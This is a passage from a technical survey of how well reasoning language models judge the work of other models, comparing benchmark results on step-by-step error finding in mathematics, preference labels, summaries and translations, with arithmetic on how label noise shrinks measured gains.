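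More recent models still have trouble judging an answer without its derivation. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), GPT-5.4 assessed candidate values for geometry problems under this condition. It favoured the right value in 78.4% of pairs, and about a fifth of the answers it confidently rejected were correct. A critic that could read the derivations labelled them reliably, but almost every derivation in that test was invalid, so a critic that rejected everything would have looked nearly as reliable.

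Unlike the re-solving account, the checking account predicts that reasoning judges will keep much of their lead when every judge receives the correct answer and has to judge the working, because the answer doesn't show which line is wrong.

### Checking one step at a time

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares several ways of running off-the-shelf reasoning models on ProcessBench. In the simplest, the judge reads the whole solution once and identifies the first wrong step. In another, it does this eight times and the majority answer is used. In a third, the judge checks each step in a separate call, given the problem and the solution up to that step, and the first step it rejects is its answer. Solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so the separate checks take about as much compute as eight full readings.

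| Judge | One reading | Majority of eight | Each step separately | Each step, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 45.0 | – | 60.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The two "Distill" models learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained specifically to score steps and is more than twice the size of the largest models in the table, reached 78.3. Off-the-shelf reasoning models can therefore match a specialised judge on this test if the user spends enough compute on evaluation.

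Judging each step separately is also a good test of whether reasoning models have learned to check steps. When the judge evaluates an early step, it is not shown the end of the solution, so it has no final answer to compare with its own. QwQ-32B still did better this way than by voting over eight readings of the whole solution. For the two stronger models, the advantage over voting was small, at 2.5 and 0.8 points.

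Checking each step separately raised the score of the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by 15 points, three times the gain for QwQ-32B. The gap between them shrank from about 30 points to 19. Roughly a third of the reasoning model's lead therefore seems to come from giving each step enough attention, which a user can get from an ordinary model by asking about one step at a time. The remaining 19 points could reflect better checking, but they could also reflect greater mathematical knowledge, which helps in recognising false statements.

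### The right step for the wrong reason

A judge can name the right step without understanding the mistake, and Tang and colleagues give three examples. In a problem about handshakes, the judge named the step that the human experts had marked, but gave 22 as the corrected answer, when the true number is 12. In another case it chose the right step in a geometry solution without noticing that the solution misapplied Pythagoras' theorem. In the third it misunderstood a geometric series and arrived at 2047/2048.

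They therefore added a requirement to ProcessBench that the judge also supply a correction that reaches the right answer. They relaxed another rule by accepting a step next to the marked one, because a mistake can reasonably belong to either of two neighbouring steps.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, location only | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
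| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with correction | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| o1-mini, location only | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| o1-mini, with correction | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |

The "location only" rows are single runs by Zheng and colleagues. The new requirement lowers o1-mini's score only a little on easy problems, but on Omni-MATH the score falls by more than half, even though the rule for location is more lenient. o1-mini still leads the ordinary model in every group, but its lead on Omni-MATH drops from 34 points to 19.

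That fall may mean that o1-mini often named the right step for a bad reason, in which case ProcessBench exaggerates its skill. Or o1-mini may have understood the mistake but been unable to finish a very hard problem. That would be strong evidence that reasoning models have learned to check steps, because o1-mini would have found errors in problems it couldn't solve. The published scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, and probably both happened. Experts could settle the question by reading o1-mini's explanations for the errors it located correctly and marking whether each one identifies the actual mistake.

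In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence that judges' explanations contain real information. They had a panel of language models look for flaws in 1,920 solutions to AIME problems, which are competition problems with whole-number answers. They then returned the 877 solutions with flaws to the model that had written them and asked it to try again. The model got 71.2% right when told only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when also given the panel's explanation and its rating of how serious each flaw was. The explanations came from a panel rather than a single judge, and many of them could still be wrong despite the five-point gain.

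The human experts' experience also suggests that checking and solving are less separate than the view implies. Zheng and colleagues asked their experts only to find errors, not to solve the problems. But whenever the experts were unsure how to solve a problem, they became hesitant and worked more slowly and less accurately. The researchers eventually gave them the reference solutions.

### Harder problems and newer models

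ProcessBench is now a weak test of the best judges, because its solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier and few of its problems require a full proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 Olympiad problems set in 2024 or later. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, all using long reasoning. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof.

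At locating the first error, measured as in ProcessBench, GPT-5 scored 69.7, o3 57.3 and DeepSeek-R1 45.4. Ordinary models did far worse, with GPT-4.1 at 21.3 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct at 16.4. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had reached 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5. Specialised training for scoring steps also carried over poorly, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B falling from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for guessing, which suits yes-or-no labels, but a blind guess at the error's location would score around 10, since solutions have about nine steps.

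The weak judges failed because they approved almost everything. GPT-4.1's F1 and its ordinary average of 52.4 imply that it approved about 93% of the correct solutions and located about 12% of the errors. Some reasoning models share this weakness. Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking on, scored only 39.3 and passed most steps regardless of which model wrote them. Seed-OSS-36B approved a step that claimed a general result after proving it for only one input.

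More reasoning helped when it went into a single reading of a solution. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its score for labelling every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Voting over as many as 16 quick readings barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. They suggest that checking a solution is sequential work, and that many quick verdicts can't replace thinking through each step. Voting did help QwQ-32B-Preview a lot on ProcessBench, but there each vote was itself a long attempt.

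Pandit and colleagues also found that judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve very hard problems, which suggests that some solving ability is necessary for checking. But when the three models judged their own solutions, they nearly always labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right as solvers. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

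The second result is weaker than it sounds. A judge that approves every step is correct on exactly the steps that were right, so its checking score equals its solving score even if it has no skill at checking. To score higher at checking than at solving, it only needs to flag more wrong steps than right ones.

In 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues reported scores for a related task on the same solutions, labeling every step as correct or not. Scores run higher on this task than on first-error location, so they are not comparable with the ones above. With all judges at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The team left out ProcessBench because its solutions are too short to resemble what current models write.

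With the original *Hard2Verify* prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues reported for GPT-5. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. When three copies of gpt-oss-120B each judged a solution and then discussed their findings, they jointly scored 82.3, 13 points above the best single copy. Most of that gain came from errors that only some of the copies had noticed. Evidently, even a model that is able to find the errors still leaves many steps unchecked in a single long reading.

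### Tests where the advantage is small or absent

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the view. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long chains of thought written by early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Each chain has 16 sections on average, and the judge must identify every faulty one. The best judge was an ordinary model, GPT-4-turbo, with an F1 of 40.8. This is the more usual F1, which balances the share of flagged sections that are faulty against the share of faulty sections that the judge flags. The reasoning models had no advantage, and o1-preview scored below GPT-4o-mini, a small ordinary model. The difference from ProcessBench must lie largely in the task, because o1-mini did so well there but had no advantage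 on DeltaBench.

Several features of the task could be responsible. The judge has to label sections that come after the first error, an ambiguous task that Zheng et al. set out to avoid. A chain of thought also contains false starts, and it isn't obvious whether an idea that its writer later abandons is an error. He et al. found that 27% of the sections were redundant and that about two thirds of the writers' attempts to reconsider their work were useless. They also selected chains that probably contained errors, so approving sound work counts for little in the test, although it was half of o1-mini's strength on ProcessBench.

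Those explanations are plausible, but newer models still have the problem. In the tests by Wang, Singh and colleagues, Opus 4.6 scored 43.4 on DeltaBench's own measure, less than three points above GPT-4-turbo's result from early 2025. The prompts differed, so the exact gap means little, but a general checking skill should have produced a larger one. He and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own chains than on those of other reasoning models, as the re-solving account would predict.

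*PRMBench* (2025) shows a modest advantage for reasoning models. In one of its error categories, a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 scored 71.8 and the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 67.3, a much smaller lead than those on ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.4 and o1-mini 72.3, but on a subset of only 394 items. PRMBench's errors may be easier to spot than natural ones because a language model inserted them into correct solutions. *GPRM* (2026), which proposes a trained step judge, still uses PRMBench alongside ProcessBench.

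The skill also seems to carry over unevenly to work outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asks judges to assess the steps of AI agents that use tools for tasks such as searching for information or handling customer requests. Turning on thinking made Qwen3-8B 5.3 points more accurate at locating the first error. On conversations with many turns, however, GPT-5.2-Chat clearly beat the thinking version of GPT-5.2. The researchers suspect that chat training had taught the chat model more about how dialogues work. An error in such a conversation may be a misreading of what the user wanted, which a judge can't detect by checking whether one line follows from another.

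## The view that the difference between domains comes from the tests

Reasoning judges may not actually gain less on subjective work, in which case there would be no difference for re-solving or step-checking to explain. Tests of subjective work have less reliable labels than tests of mathematics, and some of them are very easy, so the same real improvement could look large in mathematics and almost disappear in subjective work.

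The strongest case for this view rests on what judging a reply well requires. If a user asks how to persuade an elderly parent to stop driving, a good judge has to work out what worries the user, notice that one reply assumes the parent has already agreed, and weigh a warm tone against a missing practical step. Chen and colleagues argue similarly in RM-R1 that judging a preference means inferring someone's criteria, weighing them against each other and imagining the consequences of a response. None of this needs an answer key. If longer reasoning helps with it, reasoning judges should get better at judging advice and writing too, and a benchmark that shows no improvement may be flawed.

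### How wrong labels shrink a gain

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that the judge picks it with probability *a*. The label is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the pair and whatever the judge decides. The verdict then matches the label in two cases: when both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*), and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. The measured accuracy is therefore

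*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

The first *e* is the same for every judge, so it cancels out when we subtract one judge's score from another's, leaving the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*.

If a quarter of a test's labels are wrong, an ordinary judge with a true accuracy of 70% would score 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 60%. A reasoning judge with a true accuracy of 85% would score 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25, or 67.5%. The measured gain would be 7.5 points, half the true gain of 15. A perfect judge would score 75%, and guessing would still score 50%.

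The smaller gain is also much harder to detect. If the two judges saw separate samples, each would need about 58 pairs for a rise from 70% to 85% to fall outside the 95% margin of error, and about 314 pairs for a rise from 60% to 67.5%.

Label errors shrink the measured gain less when there are more responses to choose from. With four responses, as in most of RewardBench 2, when the judge's choice and the label are both wrong, they usually differ. If each is random among the three wrong responses, the gain is multiplied by 1 − 4*e*/3, so the same error rate of 25% preserves two thirds of it.

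However, random errors in the labels can hide a gain in a small sample, but they can't reverse it as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The factor is then positive, so the better judge still scores higher on a large enough test.

### How often people agree

We can't observe *e* directly, but we can estimate it from how often two people agree. If both make independent mistakes at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Rearranging gives

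1 − 2*e* = √(2*A* − 1)

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected human votes on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement of 80% implies that 11% of individual votes are wrong, not 20%, because either person may be mistaken when two people disagree. The factor is then 0.77. If a quarter of the votes were wrong, as in the example above, people would agree only 62.5% of the time.

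Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares visitors' votes with those of two experts, which allows a separate error rate to be estimated for each. For any two raters with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ who agree on a share *A* of votes, (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂) = 2*A* − 1, and three raters give three such equations. When GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13b, the visitors agreed with the experts on 72.8% and 77.8% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 89.8%, which implies a visitor error rate of 22%. When GPT-4-Turbo faced GPT-3.5-Turbo, the corresponding figures were 73.8%, 83.1% and 79.4%, which imply a visitor error rate of 13%. The paper attributes the gap between visitors and experts mostly to visitors' mistakes, including factual errors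 they overlooked.

The HelpSteer datasets report Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. It is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *C* is the agreement expected from chance. With two equally common choices, *C* is 50%, so kappa equals 2*A* − 1 and the factor is the square root of kappa. But these datasets record how strongly people prefer a response, and they use a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, so the last three rows of the table are rough estimates.

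| Labels | Reported agreement | Implied error rate | A true 15-point gain shows up as |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one person's vote | about 80% | 11% | 11.6 |
| Arena visitors, Llama-2-13b pairs | 73–78% with experts | 22% | 8.5 |
| Arena visitors, GPT-3.5-Turbo pairs | 74–83% with experts | 13% | 11.0 |
| MultiPref, one annotator | kappa 0.268 | 24% | 7.8 |
| HelpSteer2, one annotator | kappa 0.389 | 19% | 9.4 |
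| HelpSteer3-Preference | kappa 0.890 | 3% | 14.2 |

The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses every annotation, including those that the usual release of HelpSteer2 omits. The last row is from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which has 40,476 samples and a kappa above 0.8 in every subset.

A high kappa doesn't guarantee accurate labels, because discarding annotations that differ from the rest raises agreement even when those annotations are right. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for its helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after filtering that kept only the three closest of up to five annotations and removed annotators who often disagreed with others.

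By these estimates, label noise reduces measured gains by a quarter to a half on most preference data, and probably by very little on mathematics with an answer key. Equal true gains could therefore look unequal. But noise of this size isn't enough to explain a gain that is almost absent, because even if noise halves the gain, a measured gain of one point implies a true gain of only two points.

If people disagree because of random mistakes, a judge can match one person's votes more often than two people match each other's. At an error rate of 11%, two people agree 80% of the time, but a perfect judge would match one person's vote 89% of the time. A judge that scores 80% makes as many mistakes as a person does and could still improve by nine points. People sometimes treat human agreement as the highest score a judge can reach, however. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and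 Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, places well-prompted judges "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on subjective work.

### When the errors are not random

Labels are most likely to be wrong on close calls. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), annotators and a judge decided whether a model under pressure had held its position, given in partly or given in completely. Two people labelled 30 items. On the simpler question of whether the model gave in at all, their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.395, and the judge's agreement with them had a kappa between 0.405 and 0.469. Most disagreements in the wider check were about whether the model had given in partly.

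The view is stronger when label errors are concentrated on close calls, because better judges also improve mainly there. Suppose half of the pairs are obvious, so that their labels are all correct and every judge matches them, while a quarter of the labels on the other half are wrong. Two annotators would then agree on 81% of all pairs, much as in MT-Bench. If a reasoning judge raises accuracy on the close pairs from 60% to 90%, its true accuracy on the whole test rises by 15 points. The formula based on overall agreement predicts a measured gain of 11.9 points, but the measured gain would actually be 7.5 points.

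Errors that people share are even worse. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, most annotators prefer a persuasive answer with a factual mistake. An ordinary judge also prefers these answers, while a reasoning judge catches half of the mistakes. The reasoning judge is then five points more accurate than the ordinary judge but scores five points lower when measured against the annotators' choices. Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal the problem, since they agree on the wrong answer.

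The simple model may not fit the arena figures well. On the Llama-2-13b pairs, GPT-4 agreed with visitors on 75.6% of votes and with the two experts on 81.0% and 78.5%. Under that model, correcting for each rater's estimated error rate should give the same true accuracy for GPT-4 all three times, but it gives 95%, 88% and 79%. On the other set of pairs, the range is narrower, from 82% to 90%. Sampling error may explain some of the variation, and shared tastes or shared mistakes could explain the rest.

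### When people simply differ

A more basic assumption is that one response really is better. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses, excluding those where no one had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In the samples they examined, over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual mistakes and other errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

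In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short one, and always would. If the label records one person's vote, no judge can match it more than 60% of the time. The arithmetic still works if *a* means accuracy at predicting the majority and *e* is 40%, but the minority hasn't made a mistake, so more careful annotators would not reduce *e*. If people split evenly, neither response is better, so there is no hidden gain.

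Asking the same people again would help to separate slips from differences in taste, because someone who made a slip will often change their answer, while someone with a different taste will usually repeat it. Over a long period, this test could mislead because tastes may shift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses arena votes on fixed versions of models over many months and argues that people's standards have risen. However, higher standards might mostly produce more "both are bad" votes without changing which of two answers people prefer.

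Preference data also include questions unrelated to taste. *JudgeProfile* (2026) shows an arena prompt to calculate 1 + 1. Only 2,855 of the 4,000 HelpSteer2 pairs in the paper's sample had a usable preference for one response.

### Scores with little room to rise

Even with clean labels, a test can't show much improvement if judges already get nearly every item right. On RewardBench's Chat category, GPT-4o scores 96.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.4% and Llama 3.1 70B 97.2%, all without long reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 95.8%, or 343 of the 358 items. Halving its mistakes would add 2.1 points, about the margin of error on a single score. A ten-point gain is possible on the benchmark's mathematics and code items but not on Chat.

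A test on which models already score near the maximum can still show that training made a model worse. As a comparison for RM-R1, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate stronger models' judgments. Its Chat score fell from 95.8% to 92.5%, while its score on the harder Chat-Hard rose from 74.3% to 81.5%. Averaging the two scores would partly hide both changes.

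Malik and colleagues report that leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which restores much of the room for scores to improve. But the new benchmark avoids preference labels, so it reduces saturation and label noise mainly by testing subjective qualities less.

### Judges trained to reason about preferences

If reasoning can help with chat at all, the benefit should appear in judges trained to reason about preferences. In *ReasonGRM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge similar to RM-R1. They started from QwQ-32B, rewarded it for verdicts that matched preference labels, and also trained it on its own most confident successful reasoning. The table gives RewardBench scores. The last row is a Skywork reward model, which writes no reasoning.

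| Judge | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, off the shelf | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| RM-R1, trained from the model above | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| QwQ-32B, off the shelf | 95.3 | 80.5 | 88.5 | 97.5 |
| ReasonGRM, trained from QwQ-32B | 96.1 | 83.6 | 90.8 | 98.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 96.2 |

RM-R1 gains 8.8 points on Chat-Hard, almost exactly as much as on mathematics and code, and nothing on the saturated Chat category. The view predicts this pattern. But RM-R1 learned both to reason at length and what labelers tend to prefer, as its training data included 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2.

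Results from the off-the-shelf QwQ-32B help to test this view. With no training as a judge, it scores 6.2 points higher on Chat-Hard than the ordinary model of the same size, although the two results come from different papers with different prompts. On mathematics and code, it gains 11.2 points. The domains differ more when the gains are measured as reductions in errors, with QwQ-32B making 24% fewer mistakes on Chat-Hard and 82% fewer on mathematics and code. Saturation can't explain that difference, because Chat-Hard still has plenty of room for improvement.

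The Skywork model's score suggests that, on Chat-Hard, learning the preferences matters more than reasoning. It beats both reasoning judges by about four points, though it is a quarter of their size. Its developers also released the preference collection that supplied much of the judges' training data. The RM-R1 paper flags the Skywork models for possible overlap between their training data and the test, which makes the comparison less reliable.

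Harder benchmarks are more informative. RM-Bench's Chat category tests for planted factual errors. RMB consists of real-world requests with preference labels, and the last column gives accuracy on its helpfulness pairs.

| Judge | RM-Bench Chat | RM-Bench Math | RMB helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.5 | 81.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 78.1 |
| RM-R1 (from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 75.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
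| ReasonGRM | 82.1 | 94.7 | 77.2 |

The reasoning judges lead where a response contains an error to find, even when the category is called "Chat". On helpfulness they do no better than the small reward model and slightly worse than GPT-4o. Random label errors can't produce that reversal. GPT-4o may be a stronger model, or the labels may share a bias, but these scores are not evidence of a hidden benefit from reasoning.

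The best evidence for such a benefit is a controlled comparison in RM-R1. Chen and colleagues trained the same ordinary model on the same roughly 9,000 examples, once to give only the verdict and once to write out reasoning first. Reasoning added 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. RMB uses preference labels, so the largest gain came where reasoning usually helps least. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the reasoning, and o3 had rewritten the quarter or so that reached the wrong verdict. The trained model could therefore have learned the stronger models' ideas of a good response along with the habit of reasoning. The paper also doesn't break this result down by category.

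An example from ReasonGRM shows how training can help a judge that already reasons well. A user asks how long it takes to become an accountant. One response is short and correct. The other is longer and contradicts itself, giving two to three years for the education and then describing a requirement that takes five. The off-the-shelf QwQ-32B identified the contradiction but chose the longer response because it was more thorough. After training, the model also identified the contradiction but gave it more weight and chose the short response.

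As on ProcessBench, an evaluator can reach the correct verdict for a wrong reason. RM-R1 correctly rejected a list of sickle-cell disease symptoms, but partly because the list included vision loss, which is a known complication of the disease.

### What cleaner labels should show

If label noise is hiding the benefit of reasoning, the measured gain should grow by a predictable amount as the labels improve. The best test would keep the pairs and the judges' verdicts fixed and change only the labels. Suppose each annotator is wrong 20% of the time and reasoning brings a true gain of ten points. The measured gain would be 6.0 points against one annotator's votes, 7.9 against the majority of three and 8.8 against the majority of five. Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations for both their datasets, so researchers could run much of this test without collecting new labels.

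Keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees would be simpler, but it would mostly select easy pairs and bring saturation back. The pairs need to be hard for ordinary judges and still have reliable labels. Extra votes from the public won't help with factual mistakes that most people overlook, so experts would have to check the responses.

A growing gain would show that reasoning helps judges predict what most people prefer, whether or not the minority was mistaken. If the gain stayed close to zero on hard pairs against the majority of five, random label noise could no longer explain why it was so small.

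## The view that deliberation does not suit matters of taste

Reasoning may also fail to help, even on hard pairs with reliable labels, because some judgments leave nothing to work out. Suppose a judge must choose between two condolence messages, both polite and free of mistakes. One sounds like a friend and the other like a form letter, and most readers would feel the difference within seconds. Unlike a mathematics problem, this choice has no intermediate results that a judge can derive and build on, so a judge that writes two thousand words about the messages may be no closer to the answer than it was after reading them.

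Deliberation might even make judgments of taste worse. A chain of thought consists of words, so it favours features that are easy to name, such as length, structure or the number of helpful suggestions, over tone, which is much harder to name. A judge comparing two condolence messages could choose a form letter because it mentions the funeral, offers help and closes properly, even if the judge would have picked the other message at first sight.

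General research on chain of thought gives this view some indirect support. Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, found that writing out reasoning helps models mainly on mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate, such as recognising a face after describing it, and found that reasoning also made models worse at some of them. Neither study was designed to test models as judges. Recognising a face also has a right answer, so these tasks resemble matters of taste only in that the grounds for a decision are hard to put into words.

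If reasoning judges reliably did worse than ordinary judges on subjective work, random label errors could not explain their worse performance, and this view would become much more plausible.

### Judging summaries

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025) looks for such losses in summarization and translation. It compares DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini, its presumed counterpart. It also compares two smaller models trained to imitate R1 with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. It rates each judge by the correlation between its scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

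SummEval is a set of news summaries that people rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A summary is consistent if the article supports its claims, so a judge can check consistency line by line. Averaged over the four criteria, V3 scored 0.399, Qwen2.5-32B 0.393 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.375, and each did better than its reasoning counterpart. V3 and Llama also did better than their reasoning counterparts on Eval4NLP, a second set of rated summaries.

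Consistency was the exception, with R1 scoring 0.565 and V3 only 0.331. R1 still had the lower average across all four criteria. V3's mean on the other three (coherence, fluency and relevance) works out at 0.422, so R1's must have been below 0.344. This result matches the view's prediction that a reasoning model will gain on the most checkable criterion and lose on the others.

But o3-mini showed nearly the opposite pattern. At high reasoning effort, it scored 0.242 on consistency, far below GPT-4o-mini's 0.430, but its coherence score of 0.482 was about 50% above GPT-4o-mini's. Coherence is surely closer to a matter of taste than consistency. The Llama model trained to imitate R1 also beat ordinary Llama by 16% on fluency.

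o3-mini's standing also depended on the test. It had the highest score of any model on Eval4NLP, about 0.64, yet its SummEval average of 0.337 was below those of all three ordinary models named above. Raising its effort from low to high changed that average by only 0.002. R1's losses could therefore reflect something particular to R1, whose extra training may have changed more than the length of its reasoning.

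### Judging translations

When evaluating a translation, a judge can establish some faults but can only sense other qualities. *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026) gives an example in which a fluent German sentence renders "paper" as "Zeitung", which means newspaper. A judge can catch that error by comparing the sentence with its source, but it is harder to settle whether a correct sentence sounds awkward.

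*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* found that R1 was generally worse than V3 at evaluating translations from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23), but that o3-mini did better when it reasoned more. Moving from medium to high effort raised three of o3-mini's four translation scores by between 0.017 and 0.063 and lowered the fourth by 0.008.

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, 2025) ran a larger test on the WMT24 data, which appeared after the models' training data ended. The judge marks each error in a translation as critical, major or minor, and a fixed rule subtracts points, usually five for a major error and one for a minor one. Reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts in nearly half of the settings. They did about the same amount of reasoning on easy and hard translations, except at the extremes. They also found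 errors in translations that human annotators considered flawless, as we might expect if a long search for faults tends to produce some.

A different reasoning model did much better on the same data. In *TASER*, Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues (2025) prompted an unmodified o3 to score translations, and it ranked first among all the metrics at comparing translation systems. The table combines results from both papers. The system column measures how closely a judge's ranking of whole translation systems matches the human ranking, taking into account how certain each comparison is. The segment column measures how often the judge agrees with people about which of two translations of a passage is better, or that they tie.

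| Judge | Kind | System | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | Reasoning | 87.2 | 58.4 |
| XCOMET | Trained for translation | 86.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 84.7 | 57.4 |
| GEMBA-ESA | Ordinary GPT model with a prompt | 84.6 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 83.4 | 54.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 82.6 | 53.9 |
| Same score for every translation of a passage | No judgment | 57.0 | 51.5 |

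The last row comes from metrics that don't use the translation as input. They reach 51.5 on segments because people rate many pairs as ties, so the useful range of that column is narrow. R1 scores only 2.6 points higher than these metrics, and o3 scores 6.9 points higher. The gap between the two reasoning models is much larger than the gap between o3 and the ordinary GPT judge, so the choice of reasoning model matters more here than whether the judge reasons.

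The prompt may also matter. Maheswaran and colleagues tried several and found that o3 did best with detailed instructions about what to look for. They warn that the other judges did not receive this prompt and that o3 may have seen the test data in training. Their result therefore shows that a reasoning model can judge translations well, but not that reasoning helps. High effort did no better than low effort, which fits the view, but low effort still involves some reasoning.

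R1's score also depended on the prompt. Its combined score, the average of the two columns, was 68.8 when the prompt included the source text and 65.2 when it included a human reference translation instead. That 3.6-point difference is larger than the 2.3 points by which R1's higher score trailed the ordinary GPT judge's 71.1.

Zhan and colleagues trained QwQ-32B on short, orderly evaluations built from human annotations. Its combined score rose from 68.3 to 72.2, and its thinking became about 35 times shorter. Less deliberation may have helped, but the training also taught the model what annotators count as an error, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

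Models that don't deliberate also have trouble with subtle faults. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested four models on WMT23. They turned reasoning off for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, set it to low for gpt-oss-120B, and left Gemini 2.5 Flash at its default. The models agreed with human annotators on where mistranslations were nearly as well as the annotators agreed with one another (F1 scores of 0.32 to 0.37, compared with 0.37). The annotators agreed less on awkward phrasing, with an F1 score of 0.19. Gemini scored 0.13 and gpt-oss-120B 0.12, but the two models with reasoning off scored 0.02 and 0.01.

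If deliberation caused judges to overlook awkwardness, the models that skipped it should have done best. The four models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that reasoning helped, but it does show that models can overlook awkwardness without reasoning at length. The weakness also extends beyond taste, since all four scored only 0.02 to 0.06 on punctuation, compared with 0.28 for people.

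### Preference pairs and factual questions

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested judges on both preferences and facts. The judge chose between two responses in labelled pairs from four collections for the preference tasks, and among ten possible answers to MMLU-Pro questions for the factual ones. The researchers first measured accuracy, then added misleading material, such as a claim that most people favour the wrong answer.

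The table gives accuracy before any misleading material, averaged over three of their tests. (The history row uses two, because the third prints identical figures for R1 on history and psychology, probably by mistake.)

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 | 94 |
| Chemistry | 51 | 86 |
| History | 68 | 70 |
| Psychology | 80 | 82 |
| Emerton-DPO pairs | 63 | 69 |
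| Orca-DPO pairs | 75 | 73 |
| Py-DPO pairs | 76 | 76 |
| Truthy-DPO pairs | 67 | 69 |

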